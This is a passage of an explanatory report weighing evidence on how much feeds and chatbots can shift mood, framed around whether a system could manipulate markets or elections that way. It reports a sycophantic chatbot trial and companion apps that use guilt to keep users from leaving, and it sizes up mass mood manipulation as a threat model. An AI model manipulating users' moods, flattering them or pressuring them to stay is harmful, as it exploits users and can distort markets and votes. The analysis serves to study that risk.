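The last column matters most for a very small push. In a market, other traders can profit by offsetting the push, but an election has no equivalent. Nobody knows what the result would have been without it, and a voter who suspects that their neighbours are in an unusually good mood has only one vote to offset theirs. Rival campaigns can respond to a shift in the polls, but a tenth of a point is far too small for a poll to detect.

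A small shift in votes can also decide who holds office for years. Suppose two candidates are level in the polls, and the final margin typically differs from the forecast by about 4 points (one standard deviation). Moving one voter in a thousand from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 0.2 points and has about a 2 per cent chance of changing the winner. If one candidate leads by 8 points in the polls, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

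Football itself could rarely have this effect. In a commentary for Good Authority, a political science website, Gelman points out that each game affects only its own county, so even if the original estimate is right, a game could shift a state's result by at most about 0.2 per cent. Wins in some places also offset defeats in others, whereas a feed could push everyone in the same direction.

Shifting public mood would be an imprecise way to help one party, however. According to the theory, a good mood helps whoever is in office, so cheering up a whole state could help a Republican governor and a Democratic senator on the same day. A system would have to choose whom to cheer up or depress according to which offices were up for election. A mood that lasted only a few days would also miss some voters, because many Americans now vote by post or in person before election day.

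Small gains can also add up if nothing reverses them. If being happier led customers to buy 0.1 per cent more lottery tickets every day, and they didn't cut back later, the lottery's sales would be 0.1 per cent higher over the year. Daily rises in a share price don't add up like this if the price falls back every evening.

But people may get used to a more cheerful feed. Otto and Eichstaedt assume that mood depends on surprises. If that is right, and expectations adjust at the rate in their formula, a permanent improvement in the feed would lose half its effect on mood after about seven updates and nine tenths after 22. With one update a day, the new feed would feel almost normal after about three weeks.

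## How much a social media feed can change mood

People can get used to a more cheerful feed only if it cheers them up in the first place. In the best-known test of whether feeds affect mood, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw for a week in January 2012.

### Hiding posts from 689,003 people

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotional contagion can happen through text alone. Emotional contagion is the spread of a feeling from one person to others who see it expressed. Earlier experiments had found it between people who met face to face, where a smile or tone of voice could carry the feeling.

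Facebook's News Feed never showed people everything their friends posted, because there was usually too much to read. From 11 to 18 January, the researchers changed what it left out. A program marked a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. By this test, 46.8 per cent of posts were positive and 22.4 per cent negative.

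One group of users then saw fewer positive posts. Each time they opened the feed, each positive post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of staying hidden, depending on the user. A second group saw fewer negative posts in the same way. A hidden post could still appear on a later visit, and users could always find it on their friend's page.

Losing posts of any kind might affect people, so each experimental group had its own control group, whose members had a similar number of posts hidden at random. For example, a user with a 10 per cent chance of missing each positive post would lose 4.68 per cent of all posts, so the matching control user would lose a random 4.68 per cent. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one update that week.

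The change to the feed was moderate. If each positive post had a 50 per cent chance of being left out of a user's feed, the share of positive posts in that feed would fall from 47 per cent to about 31 per cent.

The researchers measured the results by running the same program on users' own updates, which came to more than 3 million posts and 122 million words:

| Posts that Facebook hid | Change in users' positive words (percentage points) | Cohen's d | Change in users' negative words (percentage points) | Cohen's d |
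|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 | 0.02 | +0.04 | 0.001 as printed, but probably 0.01 |
| Negative | +0.06 | 0.008 | −0.07 | 0.02 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across individuals. The printed value of 0.001 looks like a mistake, because the paper's test statistic for that result (t = 2.71, with about 310,000 people) implies a d of about 0.01. Kramer and colleagues quote the smaller number when they discuss how modest their effects are, so they seem to have understated one of them by a factor of ten.

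Even the largest effects are tiny for any one person. People whose feeds showed fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. But in the invented example that explained Facebook's Gross National Happiness index earlier, a change of that size across a whole population equaled one standard deviation of day-to-day variation.

In this experiment, people who saw fewer happy posts became less positive. A popular theory predicted the opposite, holding that seeing friends' happiness makes people miserable because their own lives look worse in comparison. This group also wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words than the control group, while people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer. A platform that made its feed gloomier might therefore lose some activity.

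### Whether the words reflected feelings

The experiment measured what people wrote, and nobody asked them how they felt. Kramer and colleagues say the program's scores correlate with self-reported well-being and with physiological measures. However, the earlier study of 34 Facebook users a day found no link between Facebook's index and life satisfaction.

A weak link between words and feelings could make the true effect on mood larger or smaller than 0.02. Suppose that the correlation between people's moods and their word counts is 0.2 and that the feed affects words only through mood. The feed would then have to shift mood by 0.1 of an individual standard deviation to shift word counts by 0.02. But if the feed affected word choice directly, mood might not shift at all.

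That second possibility is serious because people tend to match the tone around them. Someone who sees friends joking may post a joke, and someone who sees sad news may hold back a joke out of politeness. Kramer and colleagues answer that copying can't explain why hiding positive posts led people to write more negative words, or why hiding negative posts led them to write more positive ones.

This answer is weaker than it appears, partly because hiding positive posts also makes negative posts a larger share of the feed. If few posts contain both kinds of words, hiding half the positive ones raises that share from 22 to about 29 per cent, so a user who simply copied the feed's tone would write more negative words. The statistical evidence for these effects on the opposite kind of word is also thinner than for the others. For the rise in positive words, the paper reports a p-value below 0.003,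 but its test statistic of 2.19 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

Another possibility is that people were reacting to their friends' news rather than to the feelings their friends expressed. Kramer and colleagues argue that, if so, hiding negative posts should have had a larger effect than hiding positive ones, because bad news usually provokes a stronger reaction than good news. The two effects were about the same size.

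The software also mishandles negation, counting "happy" as a positive word even in "I am not happy". This flaw is more likely to have hidden an effect than to have created one. The program made the same kind of mistake for the treated users and their controls, so most of the errors cancel out when the two groups are compared. If gloomier people write "not happy" more often, the program counts those extra words as positive and understates the fall in positive words. Some of the "positive" posts that Facebook hid must actually have been gloomy, which would have weakened the treatment.

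The loudest objection was that users had not agreed to take part. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy, which is required to open an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, had decided that its programme for protecting research subjects did not cover the study, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. A few weeks after publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on consent. The journal had considered publication appropriate but was still concerned that users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

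The objection concerns ethics and does not affect the result. The secrecy improved the evidence in one respect, because users who didn't know about the experiment could not discount their mood as an effect of it. The later experiments described below used volunteers who knew they were taking part in research.

### Rain in one city and posts in another

If a feed makes some people gloomier, they may pass the feeling on to friends whose feeds nobody has changed. This is hard to measure from ordinary posts because cheerful people choose cheerful friends, friends react to the same events, and friends influence each other.

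Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, tried to use rain to isolate the effect of contagion. If it rains in Chicago but not in New York, the rain can change what Chicagoans write, and any change in what their New York friends write might be due to contagion. The team, which included Kramer, studied English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities on 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012.

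The method has two stages. The first estimates how rain changes posts in the place where it falls. On an average rainy day, the number of positive posts fell by 1.19 per cent and the number of negative posts rose by 1.16 per cent. The second stage uses an equation for the posts in one city on one day:

y = c + d + bx + γY + e

For positive posts, y is the share of the city's posts that are positive, c is the city's usual level, and d covers anything that affects all the cities that day, such as a public holiday. The amount of rain in the city is x, and e is the remaining noise. Y is the average share of positive posts among the residents' friends in other cities. Friends influence each other, so using the real value of Y would bring back the original problem. Coviello and colleagues instead used the value predicted from rain in the friends' cities. They also used only days when the residents'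 own city was dry, so that x was zero. They wanted to estimate γ, which measures how strongly the friends' expression affects the residents' own.

By one study's estimate, each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among all of a person's friends, and each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. Positive posts also reduced friends' negative posts, and vice versa. By the same study's estimate, a rainy day in New York produces about 1,500 extra negative posts by New Yorkers and another 700 by their friends elsewhere.

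All this assumes that rain in a friend's city can affect someone's posts only through the friend's posts, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction. It could fail if rain in Chicago delays a New Yorker's flight, or if a Chicago friend complains about the rain by phone. It could also fail because rain in Philadelphia often comes with cloud in New York, even when New York stays dry.

Coviello and colleagues found that future rain in friends' cities had no significant effect on today's posts, as one would hope. Their results also hardly changed when they allowed for the number of posts about the weather, so people weren't simply joining in a conversation about rain. Neither check addresses whether moods spread by telephone instead of through the feed, or whether cloud over people's own cities affected their posts.

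The 2012 experiment makes this estimate hard to believe. A γ of 1.75 means that if the share of positive posts among someone's friends falls by 1 percentage point, that person's own share falls by 1.75 points. Hiding half of the positive posts lowered their share of the feed by about 16 points. At that rate, users' own share should have dropped by about 28 points, from 47 per cent to below 20. Instead, the share of positive words in their posts fell by 0.1 percentage points from an average of about 3.6 per cent, a relative drop of roughly 3 per cent. One result is based on posts and the other on words, but that can't explain so large a gap.

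Another reason to doubt the estimate is that happy posts would multiply without limit if each one led to 1.75 more. Either the estimate already includes later rounds of spread between friends of friends, or it is too high. The rain study is decent evidence that the tone of posts spreads from friend to friend, but it is poor evidence of how far that tone spreads.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

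Another approach is to take the feed away and ask people how they feel. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that did this before the 2020 American presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Academics ran the study with staff at Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block publication of any results.

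A random 27 per cent of the participants were offered $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The others, the control group, received $25 for deactivating for only the first week. Because of this short break, everyone went through deactivation and knew the study was about leaving social media. A difference between the groups was therefore less likely to come from people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

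After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, from "never" to "all of the time". Allcott and colleagues combined the three answers into an index. Some people in the six-week group kept using the platform, so the researchers adjusted the results to estimate the effect of staying away completely. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 of an individual standard deviation, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

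The study tested 61 outcomes, most of them political. After a correction for the number of tests, the Facebook result remained significant at the 0.05 threshold (adjusted value 0.002), but the Instagram result did not (0.139).

Both effects are small. Averaged over the two platforms and the three questions, they are equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues compare them with psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which improved well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations in a review of 419 randomized trials. Leaving Facebook had 22 per cent of that effect, and leaving Instagram had 15 per cent.

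Seven earlier, much smaller trials of at least a week without social media had found an average improvement of 0.11, with results ranging from 0.02 in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 in one with 140. The larger study found a smaller effect, as was also the case in the research on football and share prices.

Some people may be affected more than the average. Instagram's effect on women aged 18 to 24 was 0.111, and the estimates for other groups were less than half that. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the study, and those willing to leave for $25 a week may have been benefiting less from the platforms than other users.

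### Why removing a feed doesn't show what a designed feed could do

It is tempting to take 0.06 as a ceiling. If abolishing Facebook improves mood by only 0.06, how could rearranging its posts do more?

An ordinary feed contains both pleasant and unpleasant posts, and deactivation removes them all. Suppose the pleasant posts raise the average user's mood by 0.30 standard deviations and the unpleasant ones lower it by 0.36. Deactivating would then improve mood by only 0.06. Removing only the unpleasant posts would improve it by 0.36, and removing only the pleasant ones would worsen it by 0.30. These numbers are invented, and the small effects in the 2012 experiment make such large ones unlikely, but the deactivation study does not rule them out.

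People also spent much of the time they saved on other apps. Facebook users who deactivated spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its mobile app, but their total time on all apps fell by only 9 minutes. Instagram users who deactivated moved practically all of their Instagram time to other apps. The study therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, which may affect mood in similar ways.

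A feed designed to change mood could have a smaller effect than deactivation's 0.06 as well as a larger one, because deactivation can affect people in ways that have little to do with which posts a feed selects. For instance, it gave Facebook users a few more minutes a day offline, which a feed that only reorders posts wouldn't do.

### Reordering the feed with a browser extension

Researchers can now change what users see on a platform without the platform's permission. Volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts the feed, sends the posts to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order. Two large experiments of this kind measured emotions, although their main aim was to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

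In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 users of X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as dislike of the other party's supporters or approval of political violence. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

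The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added them for others, while two control groups kept their normal feeds. In small surveys placed among the posts, participants rated how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.05 | −3.68 |
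| More hostile posts | +5.13 | +4.38 |

Neither change had a significant effect on calm or excitement. The result for excitement matters for the link with share prices, because excitement was the feeling that seemed to inflate prices in the laboratory, though that finding later failed to replicate.

Judging roughly from the confidence intervals, people's average anger had a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjusting for their answers in the first three days. The full spread must be wider, so the 5-point effect on anger was at most about 0.3 of a standard deviation between individuals, and perhaps nearer 0.2. This is at least ten times the effect on words in the 2012 experiment.

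Much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers asked and when they asked it. The surveys appeared right where a hostile post had just been, or would have been, so they measured immediate reactions. Anger at a post about the other party also has an obvious cause and may fade within hours. The group with extra hostile posts saw only about 11 more a day, yet its anger changed as much as that of the group for whom the extension moved 85 a day lower in the feed. A strong reaction to the latest post would explain this better than a gradual build-up of bad mood.

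The day after the experiment, participants reported how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media during the past week. There were no significant differences, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. However, the estimated change in anger for people who had seen fewer hostile posts was −0.12 on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.02, so a modest effect could have lasted.

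In each group, about three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience on X. A change to a feed can evidently affect how people feel without their noticing the change.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment. It covered Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people. They compared the platforms' normal feeds with five alternatives:

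- The first moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts and comments up.
- The second did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
- The third replaced some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about each party.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.
- The fifth added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

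Participants answered a standard well-being questionnaire about how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Taking all five feeds together, the effect was −0.003 of a standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.019. This rules out an average improvement of more than about 0.03 or a decline of more than about 0.04. The second feed, which most resembles the one with fewer hostile posts in the experiment on X, had an effect of +0.003.

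A weekly survey inside the feed also asked whether reading the platform that day made people feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". The altered feeds did not significantly change the answers, but few people responded, so this is weak evidence against the earlier result for anger.

Feeds may still be able to change mood despite these results. None of the five feeds aimed to make people happier, and some may have made them feel worse in one way and better in another. Adding news made people report worse experiences on the platforms, as did challenging stereotypes. Participants also had little exposure to the altered feeds, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, where they spent an average of eight or nine minutes a day actively using the three platforms. The control group in the deactivation study spent about 51 minutes a day on Facebook's mobile app alone. A platform that altered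 the feed in its own mobile app could reach people for much longer.

### The likely shift per person, and what happens when everyone gets it

A reasonable range for how much a feed can shift its users' general mood over days or weeks is 0 to 0.1 of an individual standard deviation, with 0.02 as a central guess. The bottom comes from the six-month experiment. The central figure comes from the 2012 experiment, which came closest to what a mood-shifting system would do but measured users' words rather than their reported feelings. The top is a little above the effect of leaving Facebook, to allow for a feed tuned for mood, which none of these experiments tried. Immediate anger or sadness can shift by more, perhaps 0.1 to 0.3, but probably not for long.

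The range could be wrong for today's platforms. In 2012 Facebook's feed was mostly friends' updates, whereas many current feeds are full of short videos by strangers. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* quotes Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker's warning that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". A video with music could well be more moving than a friend's status update.

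Very little is known about how long these changes in mood last. The 2012 paper reports no mood measurements taken after the week ended, and the anger on X may not have outlasted the session. The gains from leaving Facebook were measured with questions about a four-week period, but people were off the platform for nearly all of it. A shift that fades overnight might be enough for a trader who needed people to be cheerful for one morning, but any longer plan would need the feed to renew the shift every day.

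Whether users adapted to the feed is just as uncertain. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience suggesting that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, and they think their six-month experiment was long enough to capture the lasting effects. If so, people may have felt better or worse in the first weeks and then returned to normal, but the results would look the same if the feed had never affected their mood.

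The largest gap in the evidence is what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. All these experiments changed the feeds of a small minority, whose friends mostly posted as usual. If everyone's feed became gloomier, friends would write gloomier posts too, and people would see those posts as well. The 2012 figures suggest that this would add little. When the share of positive posts in the feed fell by about 35 per cent, users' own positive words fell by about 3 per cent. If their friends then saw these less positive posts, the same ratio implies a further fall of about a quarter of one per cent, and later rounds would be smaller still. Altogether, contagion would increase the original effect by about a tenth. The rain study implies far more, but its estimate is too high to take literally.

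Changes in what people post could matter more than contagion. Stray and colleagues point out that journalists, politicians and other prominent users adapt to whatever an algorithm rewards. If cheerful posts reached more readers, these users would have a reason to write more of them, and the feed would grow more cheerful than reordering alone could make it. An experiment on a few thousand volunteers would miss this effect because it is too small to give prominent users that reason. Changing the feed for a whole country would give them one, but it would leave no unaffected users there for comparison.

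## How much conversation with an AI can change mood

A chatbot probably has more influence than a feed over each user's mood. A feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, while a chatbot writes for one reader and can change course after every reply. If a joke falls flat, the next message can be serious. Some chatbots also keep notes on earlier conversations, so they can ask how last week's job interview went.

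An AI's influence over a whole population could still be smaller, because users usually decide when to start a conversation and what it is about. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77 per cent of use, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages. A system trying to make investors cheerful when the stock market opens would gain little from helping someone with a spreadsheet at three in the afternoon.

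Trials of chatbots have measured mood just after a conversation, mood weeks later, and attachment to the chatbot. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a chatbot can increase one without improving another.

### Mood just after a conversation

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people discussed three topics with a chatbot, spending about five minutes on each. Another 193 people wrote alone about the same set of topics, spending about a minute on each. After each topic, people rated their current happiness from 0 to 100. The chatbot group was happier by roughly half an individual standard deviation, judging from the test statistic. The difference was largest for painful topics such as guilt and depression.

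A separate language model scored the tone of the messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's average tone in a conversation followed the user's:

chatbot's tone = 3.90 + 0.59 × user's tone

A user whose messages averaged 2 would therefore get replies averaging about 5.1, and a user at 8 would get replies averaging about 8.6. Unhappy users got gloomier replies, but these were still more positive than their own messages. As conversations went on, users' messages became more positive on painful topics and slightly less positive on pleasant ones.

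A firm could probably shift mood by less than half a standard deviation. Writing about a painful memory for a minute may leave people sad, and the chatbot users had several more minutes to recover before rating their happiness. The study also compared using a chatbot with having none. A firm that already runs a chatbot can only change how it talks, so comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one is more relevant.

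Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made this comparison with 2,028 British adults over four weeks. They controlled the warmth of Llama 3.1, a language model, by altering the numbers that it computes internally as it processes a conversation:

new state = old state + λ × v

Here v is a list of numbers that shifts replies from cold and formal towards warm and friendly. The researchers found it by training on thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. The multiplier λ sets how warm the replies are, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). The researchers used this method instead of instructing the model to be warm because users can get a model to ignore an instruction.

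Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses. Everyone talked to the model for five to ten minutes each weekday. Half the people talked about their personal lives and half about British politics. Those who talked about their personal lives also rated their mood before and after each conversation.

Warm models left people 2.5 points happier than cold ones on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.7. Judging roughly from that interval, the effect was at most 0.3 of an individual standard deviation, and perhaps nearer 0.1. The effect also faded, because the lift from warm models shrank by 0.12 points per session and the lift from cold ones by 0.04. At that rate, the difference would narrow by about 1.5 points over 20 sessions.

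Arousal fell in all groups over the month, so a friendly daily chat seems more likely to produce contentment than the excitement once thought to inflate prices in laboratory markets.

Firms may also have little room left to make chatbots more pleasant. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was already about as warm as λ = 0.28. People liked a λ of about 0.5 best, and the warmest version put them off. A firm has more room to make its chatbot colder, and share prices seem to react more to bad moods than to good ones. But users would enjoy a colder chatbot less and might choose another.

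Flattery has a similar short-term effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. A second program removed any praise or agreement from the neutral chatbot's replies. People felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after talking to either of the others. This advantage did not grow over the three weeks.

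### Mood weeks later

If each conversation lifts mood a little, a month of them might add up to a lasting improvement. Kirk and colleagues tested this with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being, which they combined into scores for emotional and social health. After four weeks, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between people who used warm models and people who used cold ones (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 and not significant. The null result for emotional health is strong, because even an effect the size of the gain from leaving Facebook (0.06) would fall outside the interval.

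The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more than their warmth. People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 of a standard deviation lower than people who discussed politics. This may not mean that personal conversations did harm. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who talked to the model only once, and those who had discussed personal topics for a month were no worse off than they were. (The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is less reliable.)

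Ibrahim and colleagues also found no difference in emotional well-being between the three styles of chatbot after three weeks, even though participants were in a better mood after each flattering conversation.

In an earlier four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topics. They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77.

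After the four weeks, people who used the engaging voice were 0.03 points less lonely than people who used text, which is 0.04 of a standard deviation. The difference was 0.05 for the neutral voice. Personal topics made people 0.04 of a standard deviation lonelier than a free choice of topics. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain the fall.

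Even these small benefits of voice may be overstated. Fang and colleagues compared people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but people with the engaging voice spent longer with it than people using text (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4). Those who spent longer also tended to be lonelier. If the extra time caused some of that loneliness, the total benefit of the voice was smaller than the estimate. We can't tell from the trial whether it did, because the researchers did not assign how long people talked, and lonely people may talk more.

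*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to either talk to an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

Taking chatbots away has produced a clearer effect on loneliness than changing their style. Zhao and colleagues paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became 0.10 of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. Some people asked friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT. But the longer break had no significant effect on emotional state, during the trial or afterwards.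 The loneliness result is also somewhat uncertain, because 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group.

### Attachment without better mood

Although warm models did not improve emotional health, people became more attached to them. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness ratings were 6 points out of 100 higher for warm models than for cold ones, and they rose over the month even as people found the warm models less engaging. Warm models also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points.

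At the end of the study, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. About 23 per cent of participants grew sadder at parting while their enjoyment declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to a mild form of dependence. They estimate that one more person will develop the pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one.

Giving the model memory did not affect participants' emotional health or how much they enjoyed the conversations. Half the participants had a model with access to summaries of their earlier conversations, and they noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 against 33 for the other half. They also saw the model as slightly more like a friend. Warmth may have substituted for memory, since people thought warm models without memory were more personalised too.

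In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the flattering chatbot were 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with others. Users of the flattering chatbot also became nearly as willing to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. When the researchers let 500 other people try all three chatbot styles, 55 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one.

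The results differ by what the researchers measured. Effects are in individual standard deviations unless the table gives another unit, and a dash means that the trial offers no comparable figure:

| Trial | Comparison | Mood just after a conversation | Weeks later | Attachment or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues, 527 people, one session | Chatbot against writing alone | About +0.5 | – | – |
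| Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 people, 4 weeks | Warm against cold model | +0.1 to +0.3, fading | Emotional health 0.00 | Sadness at parting +6 points out of 100 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people, 3 weeks | Flattering against neutral chatbot | Better | No significant difference in emotional well-being | Preference for people's advice over AI's −0.19 |
| Fang and colleagues, 981 people, 4 weeks | Engaging voice against text | – | Loneliness −0.04 | Emotional dependence −0.15 |
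| Zhao and colleagues, 625 people, 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI against one day | – | Loneliness −0.10, no significant change in emotional state | – |

The voice result shows that a more expressive chatbot does not always increase attachment. However, average dependence in that trial was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it had little room to fall.

Attachment could still help a system gain influence, because it keeps people coming back. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotional pressure such as guilt, which made people stay longer. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to the title of the trial's paper,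 the advice "does not improve their well-being", so a chatbot can apparently change what people do without changing their mood for long.

### Patients who seek help

Much larger effects come from chatbots designed as therapy. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions fell more in the Therabot group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The researchers still found benefits after eight weeks.

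In an older trial, college students used Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, for two weeks. Their depression fell by about 0.44 of a standard deviation more than that of students who received only information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found that such chatbots consistently reduced depression in the short term but had mixed results for anxiety.

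We should not expect these effects in ordinary users. Someone with severe depression has much more room to improve than someone who already feels fine. Patients who sign up for treatment want to change, and a therapy chatbot teaches them techniques to practise between conversations. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it receive no attention and know they are missing the treatment.

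Therapy chatbots would be a poor way to move a market, even if they became common. If 5 per cent of adults used one and each improved by 0.44 of a standard deviation, the population's average would rise by 0.022 of a standard deviation. But the rise would take weeks, and nobody could time it for a particular morning.

### How many people a chatbot could reach

In the spring of 2025, 33 per cent of the British adults in the study by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. Use has probably grown since. In the United States, 27 per cent of adult internet users have significant emotional or social dealings with AI, according to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining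 the Digital Future Center.

Young people use AI more for advice than for company. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, though this could be because lonely people look for company. Few people of this age own many shares, so their moods matter less to a trader than these percentages suggest.

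For a system that needs to shift mood on a particular day, daily use is the best guide to how many people it can reach. If 4 per cent of adults talk to a chatbot for support on a given day, and a warmer style lifts each one's mood by 0.3 of a standard deviation, the population's average rises by 0.012 of a standard deviation. A feed that reaches 60 per cent of people and shifts each one's mood by 0.02 has about the same effect. Reaching a third of the population through the chatbot would raise the average by 0.1, but everyone who had used AI for support in the past year would have to do so on the same morning.

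These figures also assume that everyone feels the lift at once. If the conversations are spread evenly over 16 waking hours and each lift lasts an hour, the average at any moment rises by less than 0.001. A lasting effect would not depend on this timing, but the best estimate of its size is zero. Even an effect of 0.05, the top of the range in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, would raise the population's average by only 0.005 if 10 per cent of people used the chatbot daily.

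A firm could reach more people by changing the tone of every answer, including answers about spreadsheets and recipes, and an update could do this for all users on the same day. These trials provide little evidence about how much a friendlier answer to a routine question would improve anyone's mood. Their participants talked for several minutes about feelings, personal problems or politics, which gave the chatbot much more opportunity to affect them than a quick question would.

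## Multiplying the links: what a mood shift would be worth

On the earlier figures, a feed that reaches 60 per cent of people and a chatbot that 4 per cent use for support each day could each raise average mood by about 0.012 of an individual standard deviation. No published study has estimated what such a shift would be worth to a trader. The rough estimate below combines results from different researchers and years. It covers a feed because the measurements for feeds are the easiest to combine.

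return = (share of people reached × shift per person ÷ day-to-day standard deviation of average mood) × return per day-to-day standard deviation

The part in brackets converts the feed's effect into day-to-day standard deviations, the unit that market studies use. In the first section's example it was 0.8 when the feed reached everyone, so it would be 0.4 if the feed reached half the population. If shares rise by 10 basis points for each standard deviation, the return is 4 basis points.

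### An easy mistake with units

Kramer and colleagues reported a Cohen's d of 0.02 when Facebook hid positive posts, and Karabulut found that shares rose by 11.23 basis points after a day one standard deviation happier than usual. Multiplying these two figures gives about 0.2 basis points, which would make the profit from shifting public mood look negligible.

But the 0.02 is in individual standard deviations and the 11.23 is per day-to-day standard deviation, so one has to be converted to match the other before they can be multiplied.

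Fortunately, both studies counted words from the same kind of list, so we can drop Cohen's d and work in percentage points. Hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words in users' own updates by 0.1 percentage points. To convert this into day-to-day standard deviations, we divide it by how much the share of positive words among all users normally varies between days. If the feed reached everyone, the results would be:

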